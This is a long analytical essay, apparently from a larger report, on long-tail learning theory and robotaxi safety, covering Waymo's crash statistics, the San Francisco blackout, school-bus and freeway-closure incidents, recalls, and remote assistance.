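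Liu and Feng think the shape of the tail is not essential. They blame the rarity of dangerous situations combined with the huge number of variables in a driving scene, such as the weather, the road and the behaviour of other people. But the shape seems to matter too, since it determines how many rare kinds there are to learn. Their theorem also suggests picking out the useful examples and training on those. This is harder than collecting crashes because, as Liu and Feng (2022) pointed out in an earlier version of the paper, the network also needs near misses to learn what a successful escape looks like.

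Even a deliberate effort to teach one kind of situation can fail. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* cites a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. Koopman suspects that end-to-end systems make bad habits harder to correct.

The model also assumes that the list of kinds stays the same. A fleet that moves to a new city faces a different list, and even in a city where it already operates, people invent new vehicles and close roads for new reasons. If new kinds keep appearing at a steady rate, the unseen share will level off above zero.

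### Transfer, simulation and asking for help

Hutter's learner always fails on a kind of situation it hasn't seen, but a real car often handles one correctly. The car's failure rate from unfamiliar situations is the chance of meeting one multiplied by the chance of getting it wrong. If 3% of events are new and the car handles nine out of ten of them correctly, it fails on 0.3% of all events. This transfer from familiar kinds to new ones cuts the failure rate tenfold, which adds a nine of reliability. With *a* = 2, getting the same improvement from more data would take 100 times as much.

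A fixed rate of transfer provides that benefit only once, and each further nine of reliability still requires the same multiple of data as before. If transfer improves with data, the savings continue. For example, if *a* = 2 and the chance of getting a new kind of situation wrong also falls as *n*^(−1/2), the failure rate falls as 1/*n*, and each tenfold cut takes ten times the data. Engineers could measure this by withholding whole kinds of situation from training and checking whether the car does better on them as the rest of its training data grows. Marcus's theory predicts little improvement.

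How fast a learner can cover a long tail depends largely on whether rare situations are made of common parts. A hundred objects in a hundred places behaving in a hundred ways make a million combinations out of 300 parts. A learner faces a long tail if it has to see each combination, but not if it learns the parts and how they combine. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) models data of this kind, in which hidden rules build each example out of smaller pieces. The learning curve is S-shaped, and the main improvement comes once there are enough examples to work out the rules.

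Koopman gives an example in which a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign are all familiar, but recognizing them is not enough to determine what the car should do. If the pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed sign, the car should stop, wait for the person to cross, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

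Simulation lets engineers choose how often each kind appears. With *a* = 2, a fleet would need more than a trillion observations of ordinary driving before it was likely to meet the millionth kind on the list. A simulator that presented the first million kinds equally often would cover 99% of them in fewer than 5 million scenes.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) calculates the best mix of training examples for a learner like Hutter's. With plenty of examples, the best mix has nearly equal numbers of each kind, however common each is in real life. With very few, the learner should ignore the rarest kinds. If four kinds make up 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of real situations, the best mix of ten examples gives about 14% to the rarest kind. This leaves an unseen share of 4.0%, compared with 6.8% for examples drawn at their natural frequencies.

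A simulator can only present what it contains, though, and Koopman warned in a slide on simulation that it "only tests things you have thought of". This limit matters more when the tail is heavier. With *a* = 2, all the kinds beyond the first million add up to less than one situation in a million, so a simulator that covered the first million would be almost enough. With *a* = 1.25, they add up to nearly 3% of situations. Waymo's newer simulator generates scenes that nobody has filmed, so it may cover rarer kinds. In 2026 Koopman expected generated data to help with some unusual combinations but probably not to be sufficient.

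A car can also ask for help. If it recognises 99% of the situations it cannot handle, stops safely and gets good advice, only 1% of them remain dangerous. This adds two nines of reliability, the same gain as from 10,000 times the data with *a* = 2, which may be why every robotaxi company uses remote staff. As with a fixed rate of transfer, the gain comes only once, and the number of requests per mile falls no faster than the number of situations the car cannot handle.

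The car must also detect when it cannot interpret a situation. Koopman recalls slowing down for a dog that was standing oddly in the road. He could tell only that something was off, and found out afterwards that the dog was straining against a leash he could not see. He writes that learned systems tend to be overconfident in such cases and that the problem is far from solved. The person who answers the car's request for help also needs to understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve it, and avoid mistakes. A power cut could make hundreds of cars request help at once.

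### What equal work for every nine requires

Karpathy's rule that every nine takes the same amount of work describes a different curve. If there were only *m* kinds of situation, all equally common, the unseen share would be about *e*^(−*n*/*m*), and every nine would take the same 2.3*m* additional observations. Novikov explains that such curves arise when each trial removes a fixed share of the remaining uncertainty, as can happen when a learner chooses its examples instead of taking them at random. If the list of situations is endless, each nine takes more data than the last. Hutter showed that even when the probabilities fall off exponentially with rank, much faster than in any row of the table, the unseen share falls only about as fast as 1/*n*, so each nine takes ten times as much data as the one before.

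With *a* = 2, a lookup table that has reached one nine needs 100 million times as much data to reach five nines. Karpathy's rule can hold on such a tail only if engineers get several times more data from a year's work with each added nine. At one nine every two years, roughly his pace at Tesla, the total data would have to grow each year by a factor of 10 with *a* = 2, about 30 with *a* = 1.5, and more than 300 with *a* = 1.25.

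Waymo's paid rides have only about doubled each year since August 2024. If its cars are gaining nines of reliability at anything like Karpathy's pace and the tail is this heavy, most of the gain must be coming from simulation, transfer or better methods. Karpathy's rule may still be right, because he was counting work, which includes inventing better simulators. But the rule then depends on engineers continuing to find such improvements, and his experience at Tesla can't guarantee that they will.

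### Smooth scaling laws from a long tail

Hutter was not studying cars but trying to explain scaling laws, the finding that the error of large networks falls as a power of the amount of training data. Researchers did not know why this happens. Standard theory for models with a fixed number of adjustable parameters predicts an exponent of 1/2 or 1, but the measured exponents were smaller. A long tail can produce any exponent between 0 and 1, depending on *a*. Hutter called his model "totally unrealistic" as a picture of deep learning but thought it captured a true reason for the scaling laws.

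Michaud and colleagues developed the same idea for skills. They proposed that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, in order of how often each is useful. To test this, they trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks made little progress on each subtask for a while and then learned it quite suddenly, but these jumps came at different times, so the average error fell smoothly.

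They also examined language models with up to 6.4 billion parameters. The average error fell in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.083. If their theory is correct, this corresponds to an *a* of about 1.08, a heavier tail than any in the table. They said their evidence that the skills follow such a distribution was tentative. Most of the predictions they examined improved at several model sizes instead of in one jump. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta model usually underestimates how quickly error falls during training.

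Smooth progress on average therefore doesn't prove that a network generalises broadly, because a network that learns one narrow skill after another could produce the same curve. Nor does slow progress prove that the network is flawed. Novikov argues that the shape of a learning curve mostly reflects how often different situations occur, and that at least three different mechanisms produce curves that are practically impossible to tell apart. Both sides of the argument about self-driving cars would need to look at particular kinds of situation, because they can't infer what the network has learned from the average.

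### Measurements of the driving tail

The best public measurement comes from Waymo. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released 4,021 short recordings of rare and difficult scenes, including a flock of birds in the road and a falling scooter. To test their method, they used fixed rules and an AI model to search logs of 6,391,012 miles of driving, and picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. People then reviewed the results and kept about 30%, leaving roughly 0.03% of the driving, or one mile in 3,000. At that rate, Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would include about 60,000 miles of such scenes.

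This figure measures how much driving is rare by Waymo's criteria, but not how many different kinds of rare situation there are. Xu and colleagues sorted their scenes into 11 categories, such as construction, cyclists and debris. These categories are so broad that no situation counts as new, and a cyclist towing a canoe is classed with other cyclists. The search also relied on labels generated by Waymo's software, so it could easily have missed objects the software failed to detect.

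*UniUGP* (2025) combines Waymo's collection of rare scenes with five others, including Lost and Found and StreetHazards, to train and test a single driving system. These collections are useful for checking how a car handles strange objects, but we cannot use them to estimate how rare each scene is, because they contain only rare scenes.

To estimate *a*, a company would have to fix a detailed list of kinds in advance and count how many had appeared exactly once after 1 million, 10 million and 100 million miles. Waymo has logs long enough to do this.

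## How far robotaxis have spread and how safely they drive

Most of the evidence on how safely robotaxis drive comes from Waymo, because it is the only American robotaxi company that publishes its driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate.

### Waymo's growth since 2023

Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and began a limited service in Austin in 2024. These dates come from *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Most of Waymo's other cities followed in 2026.

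| Year | US cities | Cars | Rides per week | Total driverless miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | No figure | About 10,000 (May) | 7.1 million (reported in December) |
| 2024 | 4 | About 600 (June, two main cities only) | 100,000 (August) | 22.2 million (June) |
| 2025 | 5 | About 1,800 (August) | 250,000 (April) | 170.7 million (December) |
| 2026 | 15 (October) | 4,000 to 4,500 (October) | Just over 500,000 (November) | 271.3 million (June) |

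The 2024 fleet and mileage figures come from The Verge. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*, a paper on insuring driverless cars, gives the December 2025 mileage, and Waymo publishes the latest total on its safety website. Early in 2026, Waymo said its cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, they would have passed 350 million miles by December.

Journalists count Waymo's cities differently. The Star reported 15 in August 2026. When service opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities, while Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas. Herger's count reached 15 in October, in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*.

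Many of these services are small. Herger reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, which together make up about 70% of the fleet. Denver had only dozens. It is the new city most relevant to Marcus's complaint about "fair-weather cities" because it has snowy winters, but a few dozen cars in their first winter will provide little evidence either way.

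Waymo aimed to give a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but in November it was giving a little over half that number. It seems to have had too few cars. With about 4,000 cars and half a million rides a week, each car was giving about 125 rides a week, or 18 a day. At that rate, a million rides would take 8,000 cars. Waymo reportedly wanted that many by the end of the year (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), so it would have had to double its fleet in about ten weeks.

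Demand may also have been weaker than Waymo hoped. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports a slow summer in California, followed by a record 1,528,823 rides in September. That is about 357,000 a week, so California probably still accounts for around two-thirds of Waymo's business.

Missing a target by half is common in this industry. But the forecasts of the 2010s failed because no car could do the job without a driver, whereas Waymo has too few cars or too few customers.

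### Crashes compared with human drivers

The main peer-reviewed study, led by Waymo's own safety researchers, is Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles to the end of January 2025. They found that Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with any injury, with serious injury and with airbag deployment than human drivers would have had. The largest reduction was at junctions, where Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 crash types studied.

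Waymo applies the same method to newer data on its website. To estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, its researchers go through several steps:

1. They take police-reported crashes and total miles driven from state records for the counties where Waymo operates, keeping only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars collide after driving 100 miles each, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. The second figure is the fair one to compare with a single company's cars.
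3. They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes.
4. For injury crashes, they raise the human figure to allow for the 32% that NHTSA estimates people never report to the police.

The data on Waymo's crashes in this comparison comes from reports that NHTSA requires, and includes every qualifying crash regardless of fault. Waymo calculates that through June 2026 its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the percentages and differences on the website.

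| Type of crash, over 271.3 million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 15 | 404 | 96% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 88 | 169 | 48% |

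Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them the Waymo was probably the car in front. The IIHS study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Better software can do little to prevent distracted drivers from hitting a Waymo from behind.

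Teoh and colleagues, working independently of Waymo, collected every crash report that driverless car companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Only 22% met that standard, because companies also had to report trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Waymo had 64 crashes that met it in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

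### Objections to the comparison

Critics can fairly object to the correction for unreported crashes, because it raises the human crash rate and nobody knows how large it should be in each city. Without it, the human benchmark falls from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries don't use the correction.

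A second worry is that Waymo supplies the mileage data. IIHS studied Waymo's safety independently but still relied on the company for mileage. However, if Waymo's cars really crashed as often as human drivers, the company would have to overstate its mileage more than fivefold to show an 82% reduction. That would be hard to reconcile with the size of its fleet and the ride counts it files with California's regulator. Hiding crashes would also be risky, because NHTSA can penalise companies for it and the other people involved often report crashes to the police or an insurer.

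Insurance claims provide a partial check. Researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to the *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* paper's summary, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the general population of drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment, so the age of the other cars explains little of Waymo's advantage.

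A more serious limitation is where the miles were driven. All 271.3 million come from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, which have had almost no snow. Waymo's analysis leaves out the ten or so newer cities, where the cars are most likely to meet something unfamiliar. It also excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little for a comparison.

Much of the difference between cities in Waymo's calculated reductions in injury crashes comes from its estimates for human drivers. Those estimates range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's own rate varies only from 0.52 to 0.86. By Waymo's calculation, San Francisco has the largest reduction of the five cities, 90%, but IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes there. That was Waymo's worst result in the IIHS comparison apart from Austin, where its crash rate was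 4% above the human rate on a small sample. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the 35% figure may reflect inconsistencies in what the police record.

Hubbard found that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of their miles in California. Since an empty car has nobody inside to injure, this must account for some of the reduction in injuries. It cannot explain why the reduction in airbag deployments is just as large, or why the cars hit fewer pedestrians and cyclists.

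The human benchmark includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog USA calls it "way too low". Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. The average driver is the right comparison for deciding whether robotaxis make a city's streets safer, since a robotaxi replaces a mixture of drivers. If the question is whether a machine can match human judgement, a careful driver would be a better comparison, and Waymo's lead over careful drivers must be smaller than its lead over the average.

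### Whether the record has improved with experience

Waymo's advantage in injury crashes has hardly changed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that an earlier study by Kusano and colleagues found an 80% reduction over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. After about 270 million miles, the reduction was 82%. Both figures are cumulative, but a large recent change would still be visible, because more than half of the 270 million miles came after September 2025. Waymo had driven 127 million miles by then, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

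This is weaker evidence than it seems against Karpathy's march of nines, which should bring steady improvement. If half of the remaining crashes are rear-end collisions that other drivers mostly cause, better Waymo software can reduce the crash rate only so far. Waymo also moved into new and busier streets during those years, and it had to improve somewhat to keep the same advantage there.

Serious crashes are a better test, and their rate has been falling. In June 2025, Waymo reported 91% fewer than human drivers over 96 million miles (according to EVMagz), then 94% fewer over 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and 95% fewer over 271 million. These percentages imply about two serious crashes in the first 96 million miles and three by 271 million, so the fleet added only about one in 175 million miles, where human drivers would have had more than 35. Marcus's argument gives no reason to expect this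 improvement as a fleet grows. Still, with so few crashes, two or three more could change the percentages noticeably.

### Deaths and the RAND calculation

Deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are so rare. In *Driving to Safety*, the 2016 RAND report that produced the estimate of hundreds of millions of test miles, Kalra and Paddock started with the simplest case, a fleet that has killed nobody. After *n* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the fleet's true death rate is below about 3/*n* per mile, because *e*^(−3) is about 5%. The US had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower.

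Waymo had driven almost exactly that far by June 2026, and its cars had been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck and killed the rider. Neither crash suggests that the Waymo drove badly, but a comparison that counts deaths involving human drivers regardless of fault has to count these deaths too.

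With two deaths, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3. The upper limit for Waymo is then 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the national rate, although its observed rate of 0.7 is below the national rate. Waymo would need to drive about 300 million more miles without a death to bring the limit down to 1.09. It would drive that far by around the end of 2027 at its spring 2026 pace of about 50 million miles a quarter.

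The national rate is only a rough standard. It includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, and it counts a death once even when two vehicles are involved, while Waymo's tally includes any death in a crash involving one of its cars. Waymo says it has not driven enough for a meaningful comparison of deaths and does not publish one.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is 20% safer than people. Measuring a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which 96 deaths would be expected. They concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" by testing alone. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars, which would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. A fleet of 20,000, which Waymo reportedly aims to have by the end of 2027, could do it in a few years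 if each car drove as much as Kalra and Paddock assumed.

Their method also considers only the miles. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers' mailing list, objected that nobody would build such a car without many precautions, so the miles add to existing confidence. The contributor also pointed out that changes to the car or its use complicate the reasoning. Waymo's 271 million miles were driven over years with different versions of its software, and no single version has driven close to that many.

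Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they give a clearer answer. Waymo had three crashes with serious injuries, against a benchmark of 58. The 95% upper limit for Waymo's count is about nine, which is still some 85% below the benchmark. A car this good at avoiding serious injuries would have a higher death rate than human drivers only if it were unusually bad at avoiding deaths in particular, which is unlikely but possible.

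### Other companies

Other companies' services vary in whether anyone supervises the car from inside, and a large ride count means little without that information.

| Company | Nobody aboard except passengers | With an employee aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Some cars in Austin, from January 2026 | Austin from June 2025, with a monitor in the passenger seat. San Francisco area, with a driver at the wheel |
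| Zoox | Las Vegas and San Francisco, from late 2025, at first without fares | Test cars in other cities |
| Baidu Apollo Go | Wuhan and other Chinese cities. Baidu reported 250,000 rides a week in October 2025 | Tests in some newer markets |
| Pony.ai | Parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen | Tests in some foreign cities |
| WeRide | Parts of Beijing and Guangzhou, and Abu Dhabi from late 2025 | Several other foreign cities |

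Of these services, only Baidu's has approached Waymo's in size. Its 250,000 weekly rides matched what Waymo had reported six months earlier, which makes it harder to treat driverless taxis as an achievement unique to one company. Tesla's 2025 service had a monitor in every car, so it was not strictly a robotaxi service.

None of them has safety evidence comparable to Waymo's. IIHS found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars and 10 involving Zoox's between 2021 and 2024, but could not calculate crash rates because the companies did not publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and covers every company that reports to NHTSA. This method can show that an unusually small share of a fleet's crashes happen at junctions, but not how often the fleet crashes, because a fleet with ten times the crash rate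 could have the same mix.

### What an average can hide

Over 271 million miles, Waymo's injury totals are far below the human level. If rare situations made driverless cars unfit for use, the resulting injuries would appear in those totals. This is strong evidence that such systems can drive safely without a person in the car, at least on city streets in mild weather.

Waymo's crash record is much weaker evidence of how its cars handle rare situations than of how safely they drive overall. Xu and colleagues' search of Waymo's logs found that about one mile in 3,000 contained a rare and difficult scene. At that rate, 271 million miles include about 90,000 such miles. Human drivers average about one injury crash per 270,000 miles. If Waymo's cars were ten times as dangerous as that in rare, difficult scenes, they would have had three or four extra injury crashes, too few to detect in a total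 of 183.

Waymo argues that its cars could not have such low crash rates if they handled difficult situations badly, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or a driver running a red light. The argument works for these situations, because a large fleet meets them regularly and they cause many crashes among human drivers. But overturned trailers and workers holding stop signs are too uncommon to affect the average, so a low crash rate does not show that the cars handle them well. The argument also does not cover failures without a collision, such as blocking a junction or delaying an ambulance, which The Verge notes rarely appear in the federal crash data.

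## Where robotaxis still fail, and how much people help them

Most of the evidence about failures without a collision comes from recalls, regulators' orders and the companies' own accounts. A failure fits Marcus's argument about deep learning if engineers had not foreseen the situation. But in other cases they had foreseen it and the car still handled it badly, or the car did what its designers intended and the company managed its fleet badly.

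### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they also blocked streets. When a car's software was uncertain about a junction, it could send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and the car waited for a reply.

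Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on. In the rest, at most 63 cases, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car.

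Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if every stop happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings involved no such wait.

The backlog is surprising, because 7,000 crossings in the six hours before the suspension is only about 20 a minute. If every crossing had produced a request, and each request had taken an agent 30 seconds, ten agents could have kept up. Either the requests came in a short burst, they took much longer than 30 seconds, or few agents were free. Waymo blames a "concentrated spike", but in its answer to the commission it doesn't say how many requests there were or how many agents were on duty.

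This was mainly an operational failure. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation step as a precaution early in its deployment, and that the step had worked in smaller outages. It had not adapted the step to a fleet of hundreds of cars that might all need confirmation at once.

Koopman said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." An analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents might therefore have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

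Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, also wanted better communication. He said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that Waymo had responded well once the city told it about the problems, but that it needed to be "more proactive".

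About 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan in 2026. The cause was probably a shared fault, perhaps in their software or their connection to the company, because so many cars are unlikely to have met separate edge cases at the same time. The stoppage is therefore poor evidence that learned systems fail in rare situations. It does show that one fault can stop a large part of a fleet, a risk that a crash rate per mile can miss.

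### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Every learner is taught this rule, and buses make these stops every school day, so this is not an edge case. Yet from the start of the 2025 school year, Austin's school district repeatedly reported Waymo cars passing stopped buses. NHTSA began investigating in October, and in December Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update.

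A month after the recall, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo with nobody in it approached a stopped school bus from the opposite direction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes what happened:

1. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus.
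2. The Waymo asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals.
3. Another vehicle passed the bus, and an agent in Michigan answered "No".
4. The Waymo drove past the bus with its stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

Nobody crashed. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's, so several human drivers did no better. The Waymo stopped correctly and sent a question, which a person answered incorrectly. The question suggests that the car had the right rule but was uncertain whether it applied.

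In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey uses this incident to question the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. This is a good objection, because a car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it has little basis for rejecting the answer to a question it couldn't resolve itself. The office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence. That is probably a distraction, since the agent worked in Michigan and the office's complaint about licences concerns Waymo's overseas staff.

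The agent's mistake does not explain the other violations. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes a violation on 25 March, when children were boarding the bus. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. Karpathy's view can be right even if some patches fail, but the first recall did not fix the problem in a common situation with a clear rule.

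### Floods and closed freeways

In the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars drove into flooded streets in several places. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026), which summarises a CNN investigation, reports that one passenger had to escape through a window. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars and restricted service in severe weather. Engineers could easily have foreseen floods, but the depth of water is hard to judge from its surface, and people misjudge it too. Keeping the cars away from floods is a sensible precaution, but it does not make them better at recognising deep water.

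Robotaxis have had trouble with construction closures. In May a rider in the San Francisco area said that a Waymo had driven through an active freeway work zone, and the police responded. Waymo suspended freeway rides there and in three other places, and the next month it recalled nearly 4,000 cars (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp-closure signs.

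Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year, but the problem came back. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back all traffic behind them. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

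California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets too. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The department has set no date for lifting the ban.

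Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo's cars probably drove more than 20 million miles in that time, or about 2 million miles per incident. The rate per freeway mile must have been higher, since only some of those miles were on freeways. Waymo says none caused a collision or an injury, but the people at risk included construction workers on foot.

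Engineers have long known that robotaxis will meet construction zones, and Waymo's collection of difficult scenes has a category for them. But cones, signs and barriers can be arranged in countless ways, so even this familiar category has a long tail of rare cases. Failures in construction zones support Marcus's argument more than a failure in some bizarre situation would, because they show that a car may not handle every version of a problem its engineers anticipated. The traffic break is closer to an unforeseen event, although drivers in California would know what the police were doing.

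### Whether the recalls worked

A robotaxi recall usually means a software update and a notice to NHTSA, and the cars often stay in service. The five recalls below are therefore a poor measure of how long Waymo's cars were off the road, but they show which problems the company acknowledged and whether its fixes worked.

| Recall | Problem | Cars | Remedy | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
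| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update | More violations, and a new NHTSA inquiry |
| May 2026 | Driving into floods | Nearly 4,000 | Restricted service in severe weather | Avoids some floods, but does not show that the cars can judge water |
| June 2026 | Entering closed freeway work zones | Nearly 4,000 | Corrective measures during a pause in freeway rides | Failed by October |
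| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | None yet beyond staying off freeways | Unresolved |
| November 2026 | Misreading police directing traffic | 4,488 | Software update, completed 6 November | Too early to tell |

Waymo filed both November recalls on the 19th. The one about police followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Of the situations in the table, this one is the most likely to have been unforeseen. A human driver would usually remember the instruction and expect the officer to still be there.

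The other problems behind these recalls were familiar, and two of them continued after Waymo announced a remedy. On this evidence, Waymo's harder problem is making a fix work in every version of a familiar situation.

That does not prove that corrections never work. Recalls are a biased sample, because a problem that Waymo fixes quietly after one incident may never become a recall. Incident counts also tend to rise as a fleet grows, so regulators would need to know how many stopped buses and closed lanes the cars encountered, including those they handled correctly, to measure progress.

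### Advice, remote driving and roadside help

When a Waymo requests help, an agent sees live camera views and answers a question or suggests a path, which the car can reject. In February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that agents "provide guidance" and "do not remotely drive the vehicles" (Tangermann, 2026, *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*). Tangermann argued that an agent who chooses a lane or proposes a path still makes major decisions about where the car goes.

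Markey wrote to seven self-driving companies that month. Their answers distinguish advice from remote driving, and both differ from sending somebody to the car.

| Kind of help | What the person does | Who drives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | Answers a question or suggests a path | The car | A Waymo agent confirms that a junction is safe to cross |
| Remote driving | Controls the car's movement from elsewhere | The remote person | A Tesla operator moves a stuck car at low speed |
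| Roadside help | Goes to the car and moves it or deals with the problem | Usually the person who arrives | Emergency workers move a Waymo in the blackout |

In *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Markey that remote staff cannot steer, brake or accelerate Aurora's driverless trucks. Waymo told Markey in a letter that it had never used remote driving on the road. It had a tool for prompting a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had used it only in training.

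Tesla lets its remote operators do more. It said in its letter that they can take direct control of a car as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 miles an hour and never going above 10. That is hard to reconcile with the Senate testimony of Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, who had said about a month earlier that nobody could access the driving controls from outside the car. By SAE's definitions, a Tesla isn't driving itself while an operator is controlling it this way.

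Waymo's agents do several jobs that have little to do with edge cases. They check whether a car is clean or a passenger is still inside. A separate team in the United States responds to collisions, talks to police and arranges towing. After a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

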